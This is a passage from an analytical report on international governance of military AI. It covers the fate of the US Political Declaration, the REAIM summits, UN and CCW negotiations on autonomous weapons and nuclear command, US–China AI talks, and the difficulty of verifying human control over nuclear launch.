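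Further talks would soon have to cover stages that the Lima pledge leaves out, such as assessing warnings of an attack, and China may be less willing to accept limits there. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe satellites and radars that would let China launch its missiles on warning, before incoming warheads landed. Commanders would have only minutes to judge an alarm, which gives them a reason to want help from software. China could use AI to assess warnings and still keep the promise Xi made in Lima.

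## American withdrawal, wartime use and the A Coruña summit, 2025–2026

Two months after the Lima meeting, Donald Trump returned to the presidency. His administration stopped the work that Biden's had begun on the Political Declaration but did not announce a withdrawal. By mid-2026 the United States had "suspended its efforts", according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, although the Declaration had won considerable support among like-minded governments.

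### A declaration that nobody has left

The Declaration has no withdrawal procedure and, because it is non-binding, hardly needs one. A government can leave by saying so publicly or by ceasing to hold meetings. The United States has not announced that it is leaving, so it formally remains an endorsing state.

The suspension affects some parts of the text more than others. Each state carries out the ten measures at home, so the Pentagon could still follow them by continuing to test its software and train its officers, without meeting other governments. But the endorsing states also promised to "pursue continued discussions", and the United States, which convened the meetings, does not seem to be keeping that promise. The other endorsers are entitled to complain, but none seems to have done so publicly.

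In late 2025, American diplomats explained their country's vote against a UN resolution on military AI. Their *Explanation of vote* called the United States the "gold standard" for the use of AI, recalled that its military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons, and welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". It did not mention the Declaration, an obvious example of such engagement that more than 50 governments had already endorsed.

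Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain had led or helped to lead the working groups and could have continued without the Americans, but there is little public sign that they did. In February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn described the Declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done" and suggested that the REAIM summits absorb some of it. Austria, Canada and Portugal all endorsed the REAIM text from A Coruña that month, so they had not lost interest in military AI.

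The Declaration depended heavily on one government. Another country might have had more reason to keep the process going if it had already hosted a plenary.

### American policy since January 2025

On 9 January 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, released a new AI strategy. Just Security reports that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" to replace "utopian idealism". In a memo that month, the department said it would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

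The strategy allows "any lawful use" of AI, which is a real limit because the laws of war bind American forces whatever the strategy contains. But much of the Declaration covers matters those laws don't clearly spell out, such as which officials should review a system before it enters service and how well its operators should understand it.

In June Trump signed a broader directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The memorandum does not mention the Declaration, but it covers some of the same subjects.

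| Political Declaration (2023) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|
| Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for legal and civil-liberties obligations |
| States train the people who use or approve AI | Officials must set up an AI curriculum within 120 days |
| States test systems throughout their life | Officials must submit standard testing methods within 120 days |
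| States build in safeguards against failure | Systems must be "controllable", so that people can monitor and correct them |
| States minimise unintended bias | Agencies may not use AI to "embed ideological bias" |
| States continue discussions with one another | The State Department plans how to share findings about foreign AI threats with allies |

The administration has kept much of the engineering advice, at least on paper, but has given up trying to spread it through an international declaration. It has also changed the emphasis. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, and "human oversight" appears only in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

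Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's AI memorandum of October 2024, along with its "associated guidance". The guidance included a framework barring agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. The public text of NSPM-11 does not repeat this rule. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may repeat it, but other governments could not read it. The policy statement on nuclear safeguards that Congress passed in December 2024 still stands, because a president cannot repeal a law by memorandum.

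NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report relaying The Washington Post. There was still no public sign of one in early December. The 2023 version, with its two senior reviews and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", presumably still applies.

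Analysts disagree about what the update should do, and about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai think the order leaves Washington room to adjust how much human oversight it requires.

The Pentagon could weaken the directive considerably without breaching the Declaration. It could replace the two reviews with one, or let less senior officials conduct them, and the United States could still claim to be following every measure.

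### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon also had a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its contract to restrict their use in autonomous weapons, and the dispute ended up in court. Trump's memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their technology. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many observers see this provision as a response to the Anthropic case.

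The White House memorandum prohibits companies from having the ability to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. If a company shows "a pattern of conduct" contrary to this policy, agencies should end its contracts, including its work as a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

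The government is reasonably concerned that commanders cannot plan around a system its maker might switch off during a war, and that a company's executives, unlike a president, cannot be removed by voters. But the company may know better than the government where the model fails. Its restriction also had practical force, because a supplier can go to court over a contract or refuse to renew it. The Political Declaration gave Anthropic no comparable support, since it does not prohibit autonomous weapons and no court would enforce it.

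The Pentagon is preparing to buy many more autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as part of a shift from expensive weapons to cheaper autonomous ones (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command is still only a plan. Officials have until 1 October 2027 to establish a pathway to it, and its commander would need Senate confirmation (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Two months after the announcement, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The army is already reorganising, and plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous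 fires", such as artillery and rockets, by fiscal year 2028. The Declaration allows all of this because it does not limit the number or type of autonomous weapons a state may have.

### Did the pledges change what armed forces do?

Britain looks like the best example of an endorsing state that wrote new rules at home, though it might well have written them without the Declaration. In November 2024, a year after Britain endorsed the Declaration, its Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, an internal directive on "dependable" AI that turns general principles into duties for particular officials. The ministry had published those principles in June 2022, eight months before the United States launched the Declaration.

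The Declaration is more likely to have influenced countries that had no policy of their own. Several endorsers described their national policies at the 2024 plenary, but closed-door presentations are weak evidence that soldiers follow those policies. A military regulation that cited the Declaration, from a country such as Malawi or Liberia, would be better evidence. If such a regulation exists, it has not attracted attention outside the country that wrote it.

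There is better information about the United States, because Congress has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). On 14 October 2026, the GAO reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. It compared the projects with six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which overlap with the Declaration's measures on oversight and testing. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. However, four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, KJZZ reports, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after it entered service. The Declaration's measure on life-cycle testing is meant to encourage such monitoring.

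The survey is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so its figures can't be extended to the other projects. The staffing figures are more informative. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts in the division that helps teach its staff about responsible AI. By February 2026 only three were filled, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon let this work shrink in the same period that the State Department stopped promoting it abroad. Both changes probably reflect the new administration's priorities, and one didn't necessarily cause the other.

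The Maven Smart System helped American forces identify targets during the US-Israeli air strikes on Iran between February and April 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The Declaration permits such decision-support systems but includes measures on care, training and testing. To know whether the United States followed them, another government would need to know how long the analysts had to check each suggestion, what they had learned about the software's mistakes, and how it had performed in trials, but outsiders know almost none of this.

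No public evidence shows that the Declaration caused or prevented any strike in Iran. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017, long before the Declaration, and would surely have used the system without it. Israel, which took part in the same campaign, had not endorsed the Declaration when Depp reviewed the list of endorsers in 2024, but there is no public evidence that the two forces handled AI differently for that reason. The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the most famous strike of the war, is an even less certain case. Pearson writes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that it reportedly relied on "real-time location analysis", but she does not name an AI system that did the analysis.

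In Ukraine, armed forces use AI to process satellite imagery and drone footage, support drone operations and detect cyber threats, according to CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026). Some drones also carry software that keeps them on course to a target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here if the pilot chose the target first, but it would be one if its software chose a new target after losing the link. The Straits Times cites an estimate that drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. That figure includes the many drones that people steer throughout the flight, so it does not measure how many of those casualties involved AI.

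Ukraine endorsed the Declaration and Russia did not, but comparing them is a poor way to judge its effect because they also differ in industry, manpower and war aims. Both have a strong military reason to make drones that resist jamming. No public evidence shows that Ukraine delayed or changed a weapon because of the Declaration.

The Declaration may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. Supporters could point out, for example, that an officer who quietly rejected a badly tested program would not make the news. But this possibility gives other governments no reason for confidence, because an army that ignored the Declaration would look the same to them as one that followed it.

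### What the A Coruña text recommends

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, five months later than planned. Its organisers wanted to move from principles to practice, and the text REAIM published, "Pathways to Action", is more practical than those from the first two summits. Of its 28 numbered paragraphs, 21 are recommendations. The phrase "we invite all stakeholders" introduces all 21, so a government that endorses the text is inviting itself and others to act rather than promising to act.

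| Subject | Seoul Blueprint (2024) | A Coruña Pathways (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | More discussion of measures such as testing | Testing requirements in policy, doctrine and procurement; each system linked to the uses for which it was tested |
| Confidence-building | Encouraged, with no particular measures | Exchanges of information, joint exercises, visits and crisis communication |
| Human role | Includes "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement |
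| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement "especially crucial" | Not mentioned |

The most useful additions call for states to keep audit trails throughout a system's life and have a way to report incidents. If a targeting program mistook a bus for a missile launcher, investigators could use these records to find out what the software had recommended and what the operator had seen. The text also includes digital forensics and after-action reviews, but only as measures for states to "consider". Operators should have a structured period of training on a system before using it in operations, and each government should consider naming a national contact, such as a chief responsible AI officer.

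The Pathways are more realistic than the Blueprint about the human role, but less demanding. They recognise that how much humans should be involved depends on what the system does and on how well trained or tired its operator is. But they drop the phrase "human control" and everything about nuclear weapons. RSIS attributes the nuclear omission to the reluctance of nuclear-armed states, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States, Britain and France had accepted a clause on nuclear weapons in Seoul.

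The text mentions national security twice, both times where a government might have to reveal something to other countries. States should share information about their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security". They should also explore visits to facilities or centres of excellence "where feasible and consistent with national security". The text attaches no such condition to seminars and tabletop exercises, which reveal much less.

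Some exception of this kind is normal. The Stockholm Document of 1986 allowed a state to keep inspectors away from sensitive points, but it had to let them into the area. Under the Pathways, a government may refuse the whole visit on national security grounds without giving a reason. Even a government that cooperated fully with these clauses would share only its methods and policies, because the clauses do not cover test results.

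### Who endorsed it and who held back

When the summit closed on 5 February, 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed the text. By 26 February the number was 40, according to RSIS, and by July Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed 45, still well below the 61 that supported the Seoul Blueprint. The list includes three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, but neither the United States nor China. It also includes Norway and the Philippines, which had not joined the American declaration when Depp wrote about it.

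Several delegates blamed governments' reluctance to sign joint statements on the quarrel between the United States and its European allies, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. President Trump's interest in annexing Greenland had alarmed Europe in the weeks before the summit. Governments did not know where they would stand with Washington in a year's time, and were particularly reluctant to sign statements that it might oppose.

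Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, gave another reason, saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, the added detail led some governments to withhold support. But the American position had also changed since Seoul, so the effect of the detail cannot be determined from the fall in numbers. Ten countries joined after the summit, which suggests that some of the hesitation was temporary.

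Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In this game theory problem, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. Brekelmans meant that governments want responsible restrictions on military AI but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. He thought the speed of Russian and Chinese development made it more urgent both to develop the technology and to set rules for its responsible use. The Dutch government endorsed the text.

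The comparison fits a ban on a useful weapon better than it fits the Pathways. Testing a targeting program and training its operators should make an army more effective, even if its enemy does neither. But the dilemma is real when safeguards delay deployment, because an army waiting for certification may fight for months without a system its opponent already has. An unverified pledge then helps very little, since neither side can see whether the other is waiting too.

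Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states, which have good reason to worry about Russia, are missing from Spain's list of endorsing states. All five had co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI a few months earlier (Bruun et al.), so they were not hostile to the subject. They might have feared falling behind Russia or wanted to avoid annoying Washington. Neither explanation is complete, because Finland, Norway and Ukraine border Russia and endorsed the text.

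China's reasons are harder to establish. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the Chinese analyst Jin argues that Beijing doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and saw nothing in the text to offset the advantages of countries that had developed the technology first. The complaint about vagueness is odd, since China had endorsed the much vaguer Call to Action in 2023. Its concern about Western countries' lead fits its behaviour better. Jin also thinks the United States stayed out partly to avoid transparency constraints. That would be consistent with its new strategy, although the text's national-security clauses would have protected it from most of those constraints.

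In February RSIS saw no sign of a fourth summit, but in June Kenya announced at UN talks in Geneva that it would host one in Nairobi in April 2027. The United States might still attend, since it has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI, as Just Security points out. Kenya may also be able to recruit more of its neighbours, because only four African states (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) were on Spain's list by July.

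## The United Nations and US–China talks, 2024–2026

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, also took military AI to the UN General Assembly. All UN members can vote there, including Russia, which the summit organisers had not invited. The Assembly's resolutions on such subjects are only recommendations, but the votes show which governments want more than a pledge. In November 2026, a separate conference on conventional weapons decided that experts should write a text on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether the text would be binding. The United States, which opposed the Assembly's work on military AI, agreed to talk about AI directly with China.

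### Two resolutions on military AI

The UN General Assembly's First Committee votes on disarmament drafts each autumn before they go to the plenary. On 24 December 2024 the plenary adopted resolution 79/239, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024). In it, governments affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect the views of states and other groups and write a report. The United States voted in favour.

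Guterres published the report in June 2025. According to Bruun and colleagues, it was the first by a Secretary-General on the subject. That autumn the Netherlands and South Korea proposed that states meet to discuss it. *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, reports that one delegation wanted to be sure the meetings would have no official status, and others that they would not prejudge national positions. Somebody suggested a series of webinars. The sponsors settled on "informal exchanges", a term vague enough for most governments to accept.

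The plenary adopted the resulting resolution, 80/58, on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Assembly decided to hold three days of exchanges in Geneva. The only document it required afterwards was a "written factual summary" by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

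The United States had therefore changed its vote within a year. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". A three-day meeting with no power to decide anything is far from such a regime, but the Americans were objecting to what it might lead to. The sponsors could hardly have met that objection by softening the text further, since almost any UN meeting on military AI might lead to more meetings.

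### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Most governments that spoke wanted a permanent UN process but disagreed on what it should produce. Klare reports that the proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information sharing and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.

The programme left little time to choose between them. The 13 sessions covered definitions, every stage of a system's life, nuclear and biological weapons, cyber operations and the gap between rich and poor armed forces. Only one hour went to existing and proposed rules, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International. They also complain that the official sessions paid little attention to the companies that supply military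 AI and to human rights law, which applies to the collection of personal data that targeting systems may use. Most of the large technology companies that supply military AI took no active part.

Neither did Israel, and the United States did not attend. It had also objected earlier in the year to an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members and drafts recommendations. Just Security reports that the objection kept the commission from meeting formally.

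Russia had voted against the exchanges but attended them and submitted a paper. Its delegates said they could accept a dialogue on military AI if it worked by consensus and included all the major powers. They opposed any binding measures and called the REAIM summits "destructive", an attempt by a small group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on the rest. They proposed the Disarmament Commission as the forum. Just Security calls this suggestion perhaps "mischievous", since the commission decides by consensus and the Americans were already preventing it from meeting.

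China had voted for the resolution. In Geneva it supported a new UN process and criticised the absent Americans for weak oversight of their AI companies. China gives up little by taking this position at this stage, because a working group would not limit any Chinese weapon. Just Security expects Beijing to be more cautious about rules that would reduce its military advantages.

Many delegations saw an open-ended working group, a UN negotiating format that any member state can join, as the obvious next step. The Assembly can create one by majority vote, without American or Russian consent. The harder choice is whether the group should decide by consensus or by vote. Consensus gives the United States and Russia more reason to take part, because they can block whatever they dislike, but it could also leave the group with nothing to report. If the group votes, the majority can adopt recommendations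 that the states with the most advanced military AI ignore.

Ong doubts that the UN is the best place for this work. Its disarmament bodies exist to restrict weapons, which puts off defence ministries that want to adopt AI quickly. She thinks defence conferences could begin with practical cooperation on matters such as testing. Officials who run military programmes would know more about testing than most diplomats, but a conference of like-minded defence ministries would have the same weakness as the Political Declaration, whose supporters mostly agreed with one another before they met.

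The timing also made a decision difficult, because the First Committee would meet in October 2026, a month before the conference that would decide the future of the talks on autonomous weapons. If the Assembly acted first, it might duplicate or undercut those talks. South Korea's ambassador suggested using the months after the Geneva meeting to work out options.

No decision to create a working group on military AI had been publicly reported by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that no such decision was made, because the First Committee approves dozens of texts every autumn (63 in 2025) and journalists report on only a few of them.

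A vote on civilian AI suggests that support can shrink quickly. On 25 November the Assembly's economic committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The European Union and the United States both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The 2025 military resolution had more than twice as many supporters, perhaps because its sponsors asked for so little.

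### AI in nuclear command and control

In 2025, Mexico proposed a separate resolution on the risks of building AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on the same day as the broader text, but with much less support.

| | Military AI (80/58) | AI in nuclear command (80/23) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Netherlands and South Korea | Mexico |
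| Main point | Three days of informal exchanges | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems |
| Plenary vote | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions |
| Nuclear-armed states voting against | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | The same four, plus Britain and France |

In 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. In 2025, they voted against a resolution that seems to ask for much the same thing.

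One possible reason is its scope. The Assembly "demanded" that states maintain human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including any that use AI. This is broader than the Lima statement or the 2022 promise because it covers the systems themselves, including radio links, satellites and message-routing software. Much of that equipment works automatically today, and a government might not want to explain which parts a person controls.

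In 2022 the three governments were also describing their own policy, whereas in 2025 a large group of states, most of them without nuclear weapons, made a demand of them and encouraged all UN members to examine the dangers together. Agreeing could have exposed the three governments to more questions about their command systems every autumn. The Trump administration's general objection to UN rules on AI may have been reason enough for it to refuse.

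The resolution applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", though this wording is unlikely to be the main explanation. It could have put off governments that have no plan to disarm, but the same three Western governments had accepted the Seoul Blueprint, which also referred to the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

China, India and Pakistan are not among the nine opponents. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that nuclear-armed states voted against the draft or abstained, so at least some of these three probably abstained. The group regards the opposition as a sign of "grave danger". The vote shows that the opponents prefer to define human control for themselves, but not that any of them wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer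 Research Foundation, describes the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons as one of the main limits on what the resolution can achieve.

India's position a year later fits this pattern. On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. His wording is close to Lima's, so India stated the principle in its narrowest form, in the same UN committee that had approved Mexico's text.

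There was no clear public sign of a successor to resolution 80/23 in 2026. The other obvious forum is the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to whose parties the three Western powers first made their promise. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* reports that the conference again ended without consensus in May 2026.

### An instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028

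States have come closer to a binding rule on autonomous weapons than on any other part of military AI. Alongside the CCW talks in Geneva, the General Assembly has passed resolutions on the subject since 2023. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), it did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them.

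The CCW's group of governmental experts, which is open to every party to the convention, spent three years on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. Its chair told the United Nations that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The convention's review conference then had to decide what to do with the elements.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority supported the proposal. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that the European Union wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open, while the United States preferred a non-binding instrument. Russia thought it "premature" to restrict or prohibit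 AI weapons.

The conference opened on 16 November, and delegates spent the first day disputing the agenda. Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and the discussions became informal. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disagreement, around every operative part of the seven states' proposal. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", but few people seemed to know what the term meant.

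The final concessions came early on Saturday, 21 November. At around two o'clock, the draft still called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", although it no longer specified that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

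Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account is based on corridor conversations. But the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

| | Mandate of 2023 | Proposal by seven states | Decision of 21 November 2026 |
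|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "Consider and formulate" | Negotiate | "Elaborate" |
| Result | "A set of elements of an instrument" | A protocol | "An instrument" |
| Legal force | Left open | Binding | Left open, with the experts to make a recommendation |
| Date | 2026 | 2028 | 2028 |

The decision goes slightly further than the previous mandate, recorded in United Nations (2025). The experts now have to write an instrument rather than list what one might contain. They can also recommend that it become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said this possibility was "still open", Anews reports, and called the outcome a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaigner Beatrice Fihn described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks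 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The change of verb may matter less than the campaigners fear. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted a binding treaty five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas an "instrument" could be a treaty, guidelines or a mixture of the two, and the CCW's consensus rule lets any one party block a treaty. If the United States and Russia keep their present positions, the most likely result in 2028 is another non-binding text or no text at all.

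In Løvold's account, the delegates argued mainly about whether the rules should be legally binding. They also argued about whether to write new rules or clarify existing ones, but he does not mention any dispute over how states would check one another's weapons. Even if the seven states had won completely, they would have settled only that the rules should be binding.

### Why 163 votes were not enough

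A month before the conference, the First Committee had approved another resolution on autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported the vote under the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the Red Cross described it as a call to negotiate an instrument. The committee's 2025 resolution, which Austria sponsored, had similar support, with 156 votes in favor, 5 against and 8 abstentions, Stop Killer Robots reported at the time.

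The two bodies have different members as well as different voting rules. The CCW has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states had no say in its decision. At the conference, around 100 countries backed regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). That many countries would easily have won a vote, but the CCW does not vote on such questions.

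Voting for a resolution also commits a government to less than joining a treaty would. Some of the 163 states that voted in favor might hesitate over a text that banned a weapon they planned to buy. The word "instrument" let states vote together even if they disagreed about what legal force it should have.

The supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Løvold urges. Governments did this with landmines in the 1990s, after CCW members failed to agree on a complete ban. The mine treaty changed the behaviour of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way would probably be clearer and stricter than anything the CCW can produce, but it would probably not bind the countries building most of these weapons.

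The Trump administration can block a result it does not want in the CCW, which helps explain why it stayed in those talks while refusing to attend the exchanges on military AI. Just Security makes the same point about major military powers in general, saying they prefer to discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW rather than in the General Assembly.

### Did the negotiators borrow from the declarations?

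There is no public evidence that the CCW experts took their wording from the Political Declaration or the REAIM texts. Their working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The phrase "select and engage" has been in the Pentagon's directive on such weapons since 2012, before either initiative, and was common in the Geneva talks for years. The draft articles that the United States and six other governments submitted to the group in 2023 would have been a more direct route for American ideas than the Declaration.

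The REAIM vocabulary did reach the General Assembly. In resolution 79/239, states stressed the importance of "responsible application" of AI in the military domain, a phrase that resembles the summits' name. The same two governments promoted the resolution and the summits, so the similarity reflects the same diplomats reusing their preferred terms more than one text influencing another. In the CCW, where Russia has a veto, a phrase that delegates recognised as REAIM's might even have been a disadvantage.

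### Washington and Beijing after Lima

The Trump administration was more willing to discuss AI with China than with the UN. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

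As in Lima, the two governments described the result differently. Washington said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. The Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The names suggest that Washington was thinking mainly of the most advanced future systems and Beijing of AI in general. Neither name indicates how much of the talks would be about weapons.

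Neither the channel nor the dialogue commits either country to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The public text of Trump's June memorandum leaves out Biden's rule on AI and nuclear decisions, so China cannot assume that the United States still stands by the Lima statement.

An incident channel is a confidence-building measure. It could be useful if, for example, an autonomous drone crossed a border because of a software fault and the state operating it wanted to explain this before the other side responded. The channel requires no agreement on which systems to limit, so it is much easier to set up than a treaty. But the government receiving the message would have to decide whether to believe it before it could examine the drone's software, and a state that had ordered the flight would also have reason to blame a software fault.

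## Could human control over nuclear launch be verified?

The Biden–Xi statement from Lima is easier to define than most pledges on military AI, but still very hard to check. A government could show foreign visitors that an officer takes part in launching its missiles, but it could hardly prove that it has no way to launch them without an officer. Some partial checks would still be worth having, mainly because they could ease suspicion or give leaders more time to think.

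### Six steps from sensor to launch

A head of state decides on nuclear use near the end of a process that involves many connected systems. The process can last days or weeks, but a state that plans to launch on warning may have only minutes, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out. The table divides the process into six steps and compares the Lima statement with the 2022 promise by Britain, France and the United States, whose formula the Seoul Blueprint repeats.

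| Step | What AI could do | "Informing and executing" (2022 promise, Seoul) | "The decision" (Lima) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pick out launches in satellite and radar data | Covered if critical | Not covered |
| Warning assessment | Judge whether the signals mean an attack | Covered | Not covered |
| Options | Match weapons to targets and rank the responses | Covered if critical | Not covered |
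| Authorisation | Recommend an order, or give one | Covered by implication | Covered |
| Transmission | Choose a route for the order | Covered if critical | Not covered |
| Launch | Release the weapon | Covered | Not clearly covered |

US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, already uses AI. In March 2026 its head said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball quoted the remark in a speech, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

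AI may next be used to transmit orders. An American general quoted in The War Zone's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help* said AI would have to help pick the route by which an order travels "from the decision maker to the shooter". His reason was that an enemy may have compromised some of the many possible routes, and a human operator would not be able to tell which. This is a sensible use of software, but a program that can choose a route could also delay or lose an order. The 2022 promise does not make clear whether choosing the route is a "critical" action.

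At a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025), one presenter described two other uses, logistics and predictive maintenance, as low-risk. Presenters were also less concerned about AI advice when people had time to check it than when they had to decide quickly without checking it. By that standard, the same program could be more dangerous during an alert than in peacetime planning.

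A mistake would probably matter most in warning assessment, and developers have little data to train a system for it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that there have been few nuclear crises to learn from.

### Showing a person and ruling out a machine

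If inspectors visited a launch centre and watched two officers authenticate an order and turn their keys, they would learn that two people can launch missiles from that centre. They would still not know whether the missiles can receive an order another way.

Nuclear powers build alternative routes for launch commands so that an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by destroying one headquarters. American Minuteman missiles, for example, can receive launch commands by radio from an aircraft if their underground launch centres are out of action. An inspector who found a second route would have to establish whether a person or a program sends commands through it. Examining the missile would not help, because it responds to a valid code from either.

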